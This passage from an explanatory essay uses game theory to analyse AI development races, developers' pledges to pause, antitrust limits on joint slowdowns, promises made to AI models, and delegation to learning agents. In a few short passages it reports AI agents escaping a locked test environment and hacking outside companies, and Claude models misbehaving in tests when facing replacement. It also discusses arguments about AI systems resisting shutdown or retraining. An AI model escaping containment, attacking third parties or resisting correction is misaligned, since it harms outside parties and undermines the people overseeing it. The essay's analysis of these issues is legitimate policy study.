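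Now suppose firm 1 can commit to a policy before firm 2 chooses. The following payoffs use the second model, with both firms at the safe level and a constant hazard of 0.9.

| Firm 1 commits to | Firm 2's best response | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Pacing, whatever firm 2 does | Race | 0.256 | 0.417 |
| Pacing as long as firm 2 does, and otherwise racing | Pace | 0.400 | 0.400 |

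A commitment to unconditional restraint is the worst of the three for firm 1, because firm 2 takes advantage of it by racing and the danger remains. The conditional commitment does lead firm 2 to pace. Firm 1 would not regret carrying out its threat to race, since racing is already its best response to a racing rival. The commitment helps by assuring firm 2, which no longer has to guess which equilibrium firm 1 is playing. If the hazard were above 1, unconditional pacing would also be safe, because firm 2 would prefer pacing to racing alone.

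In the first model, a conditional commitment could get both firms to stop early, which expectations alone cannot do. Suppose firm 1 binds itself to stop at 0.56 years if firm 2 has stopped by then, and to carry on to 2.29 years otherwise. Firm 2 then stops, because its payoff is 10.1 if it stops and at most 8.7 if it carries on. Without the commitment, firm 2 would not risk stopping, because firm 1 would do better to carry on, for a payoff of 12.6. The commitment would cut the chance of disaster from 53% to 12%. Its value depends on firm 2 being able to check that it is binding, which is much harder than checking whether a firm has stopped.

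### Why other models reach different conclusions

Work on this subject largely began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of $n$ teams chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1 and cannot change it later. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, so when $\mu$ is low, winning depends more on cutting safety than on skill. A team's enmity, $e$, measures how much it minds a rival's success, and at $e = 1$ the team minds this as much as a disaster.

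If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1.5$, the chance is 25%. It rises to 50% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 52% if every team knows the capability of all teams. More information makes the race more dangerous, which seems to contradict the case for openness.

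The two results concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is, and a close race tempts them to cut corners. They choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rival is doing while they can still change course. A policy of openness would probably reveal both kinds of information, so its effect would depend on which mattered more.

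In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Adding firms increases both total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though winning has a negative expected value, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

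Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices among the policies that can help. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, a firm's credible commitment to slow down should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. The firm is like the price leader in a duopoly, whose rival follows it part of the way. In this model even an unconditional commitment can lead rivals to slow down somewhat, whereas in the pacing example it had no such effect. If rivals respond by degrees, a developer could slow down a little first and see whether they follow.

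Governments face a similar choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the researchers base loosely on surveys of experts. Write $C$ for the cost of losing control, relative to the benefit of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and the states are evenly matched, their formulas give the following results at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot:

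- If $C$ is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If $C$ is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause only if the other does.
- If $C$ is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The middle range again has two equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on trust. When one state is well ahead, the other may not match its restraint. If the leading state would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, then for $C$ between about 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses and the other races to catch up. A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing means developing as safely as possible. Because each state chooses only once, neither can reward the other for pausing. Roussel and colleagues argue from polls and expert statements that governments' estimates of $C$ are rising, but that evidence doesn't show whether the estimates have passed 1.6.

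Some models leave even less room for restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to delay, because the loser expects to be doomed anyway. Verification slows that race at first but makes its last stage less stable. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points to the opposite danger, that firms will hold back too long in order to learn from their rivals' experiments.

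### People and language models in a development race

All these results assume that players work out their best responses. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models behave in a development race with how people behaved in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han.

Two players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in each round. Safe adds 1 to a player's progress and Unsafe adds 1.5. Unsafe also has a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for Safe. The race ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and after each later round. The player with the most progress wins 100, or the two split it if they tie. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% multiplied by the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe.

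In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play Safe get 59 each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize, and its expected payoff rises to about 99 even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both always play Unsafe at that risk, each has an expected payoff of only 6.8. Each player therefore has a strong incentive to edge ahead but also a strong reason to avoid an all-out race.

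Pham and colleagues had seven models play against copies of themselves, collected 60 sequences of play from each model, and compared these with 340 sequences from people. The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

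People tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe and Safe with Safe. In a statistical model trained to predict people's next choice, the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the information the model relied on. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, which mostly played Safe regardless. Claude Opus 5 was following the risk level rather than its rival, even though its figure was 43%. The figure was high because Claude Opus 5 and the copy of itself it played against both almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

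The human results give some reason to expect rivals to return a developer's restraint, but the models' average scores give little. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the information used to predict its choices. The models were also easy to steer. Changing a line in the prompt from the most cautious personality to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in every model that Pham and colleagues tested this way.

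It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. The researchers ran their main test of understanding on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The game also leaves out the shared danger that drives Fudenberg and Koh's results, since only a winner can suffer the setback. A reckless rival can harm a player who falls behind only by taking the prize, so the experiment tests whether players reciprocate restraint, but not whether fear of a common disaster makes them do so.

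## Whether developers' pledges can be believed

A developer that promises to pause if its models become dangerous usually makes the promise long before it has to keep it, and its incentives may change in the meantime. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyses this problem, known as time inconsistency. A policy that was best to announce may not be best to carry out once others have responded. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it would like people to believe that it will never build flood defences there. But once people have built houses there, protecting them becomes the better policy, and people build because they foresee this.

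The same can happen with a pledge to pause. Suppose the pledge brings a developer goodwill worth 3 from staff, customers and lawmakers, and there is a 30% chance that it will have to pause and lose 8. Making and keeping the pledge is worth $3 - 0.3 \times 8 = 0.6$ on average, so the developer can make it sincerely. But if it has to pause and would lose only 5 by withdrawing the pledge, it will withdraw. Anyone who works this out in advance has no reason to offer the goodwill.

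The developer could also break the pledge quietly. Write $C$ for the cost of keeping the pledge, $W$ for the cost of openly withdrawing it, $P$ for the penalty if others discover a breach, and $q$ for the chance that they do. A self-interested developer keeps its pledge only if

$$C \le \min(W,\; qP).$$

Better monitoring raises $q$ and fines raise $P$, but neither helps if the developer loses little by withdrawing from the pledge. Increasing only the loss from withdrawal doesn't work either, because the developer can then break the pledge in secret.

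### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading for catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, calls the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

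By May 2025, Anthropic had changed its position on rivals. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge that risk publicly and to press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the unilateral pledge altogether. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished only after stronger models had appeared. The company also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards future models would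 need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The models of pausing support this last argument, since a firm that commits to restraint whatever its rival does can end up worse off than in a race. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made a pledge that didn't depend on rivals. It abandoned the pledge as the more expensive safeguards came closer to being required, which is what time inconsistency predicts. By then the company had also learned more about how hard dangerous abilities are to measure, and the timing alone can't show which reason mattered more.

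Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals for safety, which it says are not hard commitments, and risk reports every three to six months. It also made two promises to delay that depend on its competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
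- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their safety and delay if necessary.

A promise to match rivals is easier to believe because the developer loses less by keeping it. If the developer in the invented example lost 2 by pausing when its rivals also paused, it would do better to pause than to lose 5 by withdrawing. But Anthropic's promises would rarely apply. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 33% of the time. If even one careless competitor has a comparable model, neither promise requires a delay. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence about its competitors.

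Critics saw the change as a broken promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Investors seemed less troubled. The company's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), although nobody can know how they would have traded with the pledge still in force.

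Allowing developers to change their pledges can be reasonable. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because, according to Anthropic (2026), the shorter one encouraged rushed work. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction like this from a retreat, but a policy that couldn't be changed would have kept the mistake in place.

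The pledge also had effects while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that such frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Other developers therefore followed Anthropic in writing policies, but that doesn't show that they would have paused.

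### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and requires safeguards for each. It lets the company adjust these safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it is more protective.

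Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. Its conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote of the same year, but they still let the least careful developer set the standard that others need only exceed. The test of overall risk is also weaker when several firms apply it separately, because five developers might each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster and each call its own share negligible.

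OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations but can't block a decision. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model with Critical hacking ability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. In August, it found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level.

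OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Other work on Astra continued under new security rules, and the company estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. So OpenAI did make real sacrifices. But the public couldn't check whether it had kept its pledge, because OpenAI decided which safeguards were adequate and announced at the same time that it would revise the framework. TechSpot noted that OpenAI gave no start or end date for the wider slowdown. The company also had a reason to slow down apart from the pledge, because it had just suffered an embarrassing security failure.

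Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI in slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Nick Moës, head of the non-profit The Future Society, warning that a company that kept slowing alone could be "replaced by Anthropic".

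### Calls to slow down together

Other statements in 2026 asked for collective restraint but did not promise any. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause AI development together, according to Quartz (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company as saying that this would require agreement among several well-funded labs in several countries. Anthropic also wanted a credible way for labs to show that they had slowed. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also pointed out that the company was preparing to go public.

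In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI if this became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic head Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Both companies endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories acknowledged that competition prevented any one lab from slowing alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

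Cheap talk like this can help when firms are willing to slow down together but fear that others will race. However, a firm that plans to race also gains if its rivals slow down, as in the pacing example from the previous section. It has the same reason to call for restraint as a sincere firm does, so rivals learn little from the call. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this general point about cheap talk in 1990.

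The pledges differ in who could detect a breach, who could punish it and how much withdrawal costs.

| Pledge | Who could see a breach | Who could punish it | Cost of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Staff and directors, and outsiders if Anthropic disclosed it | The board, or staff and customers by leaving | Public criticism, but no fine |
| Anthropic's 2026 promises that depend on rivals | Mainly Anthropic, and outside reviewers in some cases | The board, or staff and customers by leaving | Board approval and a published new version |
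| OpenAI's limits on adjusting to rivals | Staff, and outsiders if OpenAI made the promised announcement | The board, which can reverse decisions | A decision by OpenAI's leadership, which the board can reverse |
| The 2026 calls to slow down | Nobody, since they promise no particular action | Nobody | Some embarrassment |

### Making pledges harder to withdraw

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can seek a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for a violation. But a developer can withdraw a pledge without penalty by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

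Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises separate from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and EU rules, and kept practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. This may be sensible drafting, but it can mean that the law doesn't cover the promises that matter most. Minimum safety standards written into law are harder to escape because a developer can't repeal them.

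A notice period would make a pledge slower to withdraw. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules take effect only after two years, with room for emergencies. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the company can withdraw a pledge on the day it announces the change. If it had to give a year's notice, it couldn't avoid a six-month pause by rewriting the policy. The notice period would have to be binding too, for example through a contract with an outside body that could enforce it.

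Outside reviewers make breaches easier to detect. Anthropic must commission an external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on its policy, gained the power to request a review itself and to approve or reject the reviewers. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a training run.

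### Voluntary agreements with sanctions

Developers could also agree to be safe and punish those who break the agreement. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this arrangement with punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer has promised anything.

In the model, two developers race for a prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost each round, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed $s$. If they finish together, they split the prize. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability $p_r$. In the main examples, $s$ is 1.5 and the prize is worth 100 for each round of a safe race. The table gives each developer's approximate payoff per round, leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way.

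| Risk to an unsafe winner | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

Safety is better for the two developers together when $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/s$, or 33% here. Han and colleagues then imagine a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. In a large population, safety tends to spread if it does better than unsafe play against an even mixture of the two. At a risk of 60%, safe developers average 25 against this mixture and unsafe ones average 45, so unsafe play spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. The condition for safety to spread is

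$$\frac{1}{2} > \frac{3}{2}(1 - p_r)s, \quad \text{or} \quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s},$$

which is 78% here. Between 33% and 78%, developers need some outside reason to be safe.

Han and colleagues let each pair make an agreement before the race. A developer can sign and keep its word, sign and cheat, or refuse to sign and play either safe or unsafe. Some signers also punish cheats. They play safe only if the other developer signs, so one that refuses can't take advantage of their restraint. At a risk of 60%, two such signers earn about 50 each, but a signer and an unsafe non-signer earn only about 30 each.

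Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. In the favourable case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is now faster. If punishing instead reduces the punisher's speed by 1, the punisher stops and some cheats survive.

When the risk is low, the most common strategy is to refuse the agreement and develop unsafely, which benefits both developers in this model. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, signers who punish cheats become the most common, and at higher risks most developers develop safely without signing. Blanket punishment does worse. If it is effective and barely reduces the punisher's payoff, it suppresses risk-taking even where developers would gain from it. If it greatly reduces the punisher's payoff, it leaves too much unsafe development in the middle range. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside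 institution did the punishing.

Their conclusion assumes that everyone can see who has cheated and that punishment slows the cheat. It also assumes that developers learn by copying others over many races, whereas the real industry has a handful of leading firms and may not get a second chance after a disaster. The model also includes only the developers' losses. At a 20% risk of disaster, unsafe development stops being better overall if the harm to everyone else would exceed about two-thirds of the value of the prize. Letting developers refuse the agreement is therefore much harder to defend when the risks are catastrophic.

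### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law makes such agreements legally risky. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output, which a joint slowdown might resemble. If developers jointly punished one that broke the agreement, for instance by cutting it off from suppliers, they could also face a claim of organising an illegal boycott.

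Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar statements aren't enough to support that claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs who allege parallel behaviour must include facts that suggest an agreement. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act,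 as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did.

A public offer to slow down if others do is legally riskier than a unilateral pledge. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to describe how it would end a price war if its rival cooperated. A safety proposal might fare better than an offer to raise prices, but the two have a similar structure. Developers therefore face the least legal risk when they make unilateral pledges, but competition gives them the most reason to abandon pledges of that kind.

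Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI head Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption could also help developers hide price fixing or efforts to keep out new competitors. A government could avoid much of this problem by imposing the same limit on every developer.

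### Promises to AI systems

Developers have also begun to make promises to the models they train. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and revealing it is worth 10 to the developer but leaves the model worse off by 4, because the developer will then retrain it. The developer offers something the model values at 6. Both would gain from the exchange, but once the model has revealed the flaw, the developer can keep what it offered, and a model that expects this will not reveal the flaw.

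In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that legal rights for AI systems could solve this kind of problem. They consider highly capable AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. People would want to switch such a system off or retrain it, and it would want to resist. In their model, each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer peace. A general promise of peace wouldn't help, because neither side could enforce it.

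Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, and both would lose the gains from future trade if they fought. Giving AI systems the right to sue would also benefit people, because it would make people's promises to them credible. Schelling made the same point about companies in *The Strategy of Conflict*: "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise".

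The proposal has its own time-inconsistency problem, because people would control the courts and could repeal the rights once they had received what they wanted. The rights might also help a hostile system gather money and allies. A system that became powerful enough to take what it wanted might no longer need to trade, so the arrangement could fail just when people most depended on it.

The promises developers have made so far have no such formal support. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One reason for these commitments was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced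 replacement.

The promise to keep the weights is fairly believable because storage is cheap. But few outsiders could check whether Anthropic had kept it, and a retired model could not detect a breach or object to one. The promise could also have conflicted with Anthropic's scaling policy, which at the time required the company to delete a model's weights if it couldn't protect them adequately. In an emergency, Anthropic might have had to break one pledge to keep the other.

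A model has less reason than a person to trust such promises. The developer chooses what the model learns and can train it to believe that the company keeps its word. The developer also controls what the model sees in use, so it can invent a contract, a payment or a message from a trusted outsider. Developers have good reason to do this, because they need to know how a model will behave when it believes the stakes are real. But the more often they do it, the less reason a model has to believe a genuine offer.

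A public record of kept promises would make a developer's pledges more credible, particularly if outside organisations confirmed it and it reached later models through their training data. A third party could also hold the promised payment and release it once the model had done its part. Both remedies require the model to recognise genuine evidence. A developer could reserve a special phrase for genuine offers and promise never to use it in a test, but the model would have to trust that promise too.

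## Handing decisions to AI agents whose policy others can learn

A firm that delegates its pricing or output decisions to an AI agent has to give the agent a goal. Choosing that goal can be a first move, because rivals who know the goal will respond to it. Economists studying human managers found in the 1980s that an owner who wants profit can often earn more by giving the manager a goal other than the firm's own profit.

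### Why an owner might want an agent that ignores costs

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner pays a manager based on $\alpha$ times profit plus $1 - \alpha$ times sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then choose how much to sell.

In the quantity duopoly from the first section, production costs nothing, so revenue and profit are the same thing. To separate them, let each unit cost 3 to make and let the price be $15 - q_1 - q_2$. The margin on each unit is still $12 - q_1 - q_2$, so profits are what they were before. Writing $P$ for the price, manager 1 maximises

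$$\alpha (P - 3) q_1 + (1 - \alpha) P q_1 = (P - 3\alpha)\, q_1.$$

The manager therefore acts as if each unit cost only $3\alpha$. A manager paid on revenue alone ignores costs and sells $(15 - q_2)/2$. If firm 2's manager still maximises profit and sells $(12 - q_1)/2$, the managers sell 6 and 3. This is the Stackelberg outcome, although the managers choose at the same time.

| What the managers maximise | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
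|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Manager 1 maximises revenue, manager 2 profit | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both maximise 20% profit and 80% revenue | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Firm 2's owner has the same incentive, and the last row shows the equilibrium when both owners act on it. Each firm earns less than if both managers had maximised profit, but if one owner alone went back to telling the manager to maximise profit, that owner would earn only 10.2.

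When firms compete on price, the owners' incentives are reversed. Each wants a manager who charges more than the profit-maximising price, because the rival will then charge more too. If we add a unit cost of 3 to the price duopoly from the first section, both firms charge 7 and each earn 16 when their managers maximise profit. In the equilibrium between owners, each manager acts as if the unit cost were 7, so both firms charge 11 and each earn 32. Delegation therefore makes buyers much worse off here, although it helps them in the earlier market.

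Fershtman and Judd point out that if an owner orders the manager to sell a fixed amount, the manager can't adapt to changes in demand or costs that the owner can't see. Setting a goal instead leaves the manager free to adapt, and this flexibility is also the main reason to use an AI agent rather than a fixed rule.

### Secret and changeable instructions

This works only if the rival knows the instruction. With a secret instruction, firm 1 is like a leader that can still revise its choice. If firm 2 cut its sales, firm 1's owner would privately tell the manager to maximise profit. Firm 2 expects this, so it doesn't cut its sales, and both firms sell 4. Publishing the instruction doesn't help if the owner can secretly replace it afterwards, and a firm can rewrite an AI agent's prompt in seconds.

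Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts can't serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that an owner includes only to motivate a manager or share risk with one may also commit the firm. This seems less likely with software, which needs neither a reward for effort nor protection from risk.

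Some evidence suggests that disclosure matters in practice. *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield, 2018) studies a US rule, phased in during 2006 and 2007, that made public companies describe their executives' pay in detail. In industries where firms tend to cut back when a rival expands, about 10% of companies adopted revenue-based pay for the first time in their first year under the rule, whereas only about 15% had used it before. The increase was more than 15% among companies with above-median market shares and less than 7% among the rest, as we would expect if the aim was to influence rivals. Bloomfield found no such pattern in industries where firms tend to match a rival's aggression.

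Rivals also seemed to respond. After the rule took effect, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a company's own production costs, which Bloomfield uses as a measure of output. There was no such link before the rule. Sorting industries by type of competition is difficult, and the findings about rivals are correlations, but the timing fits Katz's argument well.

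### What a learning agent commits its owner to

Many software agents learn from experience instead of following a fixed goal into a calculated equilibrium. A common standard for such agents uses regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by always playing the single action that looks best in hindsight. If $x_t$ is the opponent's action in round $t$ and $y_t$ is the agent's, its regret after $T$ rounds is

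$$\max_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_F(x_t, y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_F(x_t, y_t).$$

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. Several simple algorithms have this property, which seems to offer good protection.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a patient opponent facing a no-regret learner can get an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg leader's, as long as the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The opponent repeatedly plays the leader's mixed strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly best. The learner finds that reply by itself, without the opponent announcing or committing to anything, so a firm that deploys a no-regret learner has in effect committed itself to being the follower.

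The two-by-two game shows how many rounds this takes. Suppose the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$, a typical rate. If the leader plays U with probability 0.45, the learner loses 0.1 each time it plays L instead of R. Over 10,000 rounds its regret is at most 100, so it can play L at most 1,000 times, and the leader averages at least 3.25 per round. Over a million rounds, that guarantee rises to 3.43. If the leader instead plays U with probability 0.49, it is guaranteed only 2.49 over 10,000 rounds, because the learner loses just 0.02 each time it plays L and so may play it half the time.

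A no-regret learner with only two actions can't be pushed any further, so the leader can average at most 3.5 in the long run. Deng and colleagues give this example of a learner with three actions that can be pushed further. The leader's payoff comes first, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, $\epsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

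The Stackelberg payoff here is 0. The leader would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Middle. Suppose the follower is an agent that plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, as many popular no-regret algorithms approximately do. The leader plays Top for the first 500 rounds, and the agent settles on Left. By then Left's total is slightly above 0, Right's is 0 and Middle's is −500. The leader switches to Bottom. Left's total soon drops below 0, so the agent moves to Right. It stays there because Middle's total takes the remaining 500 rounds to climb back to 0. The leader earns 2 a round for almost the whole second half, which averages about 1 a round over the full 1,000 rounds.

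The agent ends with almost no regret, since no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. But it would have earned about 500 more by playing Middle in the rounds where it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by comparing what the agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with the best alternative for those rounds. Deng and colleagues proved that against a learner with no swap regret, no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg payoff. A firm can choose an algorithm with this property, but its agent will still be a follower.

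*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that the opponent's guarantee can fail against two or more learners, because the learners' joint behaviour may be worse for the opponent than any equilibrium they would reach by choosing independently. The opponent also needs to know the learner's payoffs or find the right lottery by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds this experiment takes grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner uses a common no-regret algorithm. Against a safer learner, one with no swap regret, the experiment takes far fewer rounds.

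### Misleading your own agent

If both users play through learning agents, they don't directly choose how to play, but they still choose what to tell their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that users often gain by lying to their own agents.

In one of their examples, two firms compete on quantity and each tells its agent what production costs. If both tell the truth, each earns 1/36. If only one understates its costs, it earns 1/32. If both understate their costs by the amount that is best for each, each earns 1/50. Multiplied by 576, these figures are the 16, 18 and 11.5 in the table of managers' goals above. The figures match because telling an agent that costs are low has the same effect as paying a manager for revenue.

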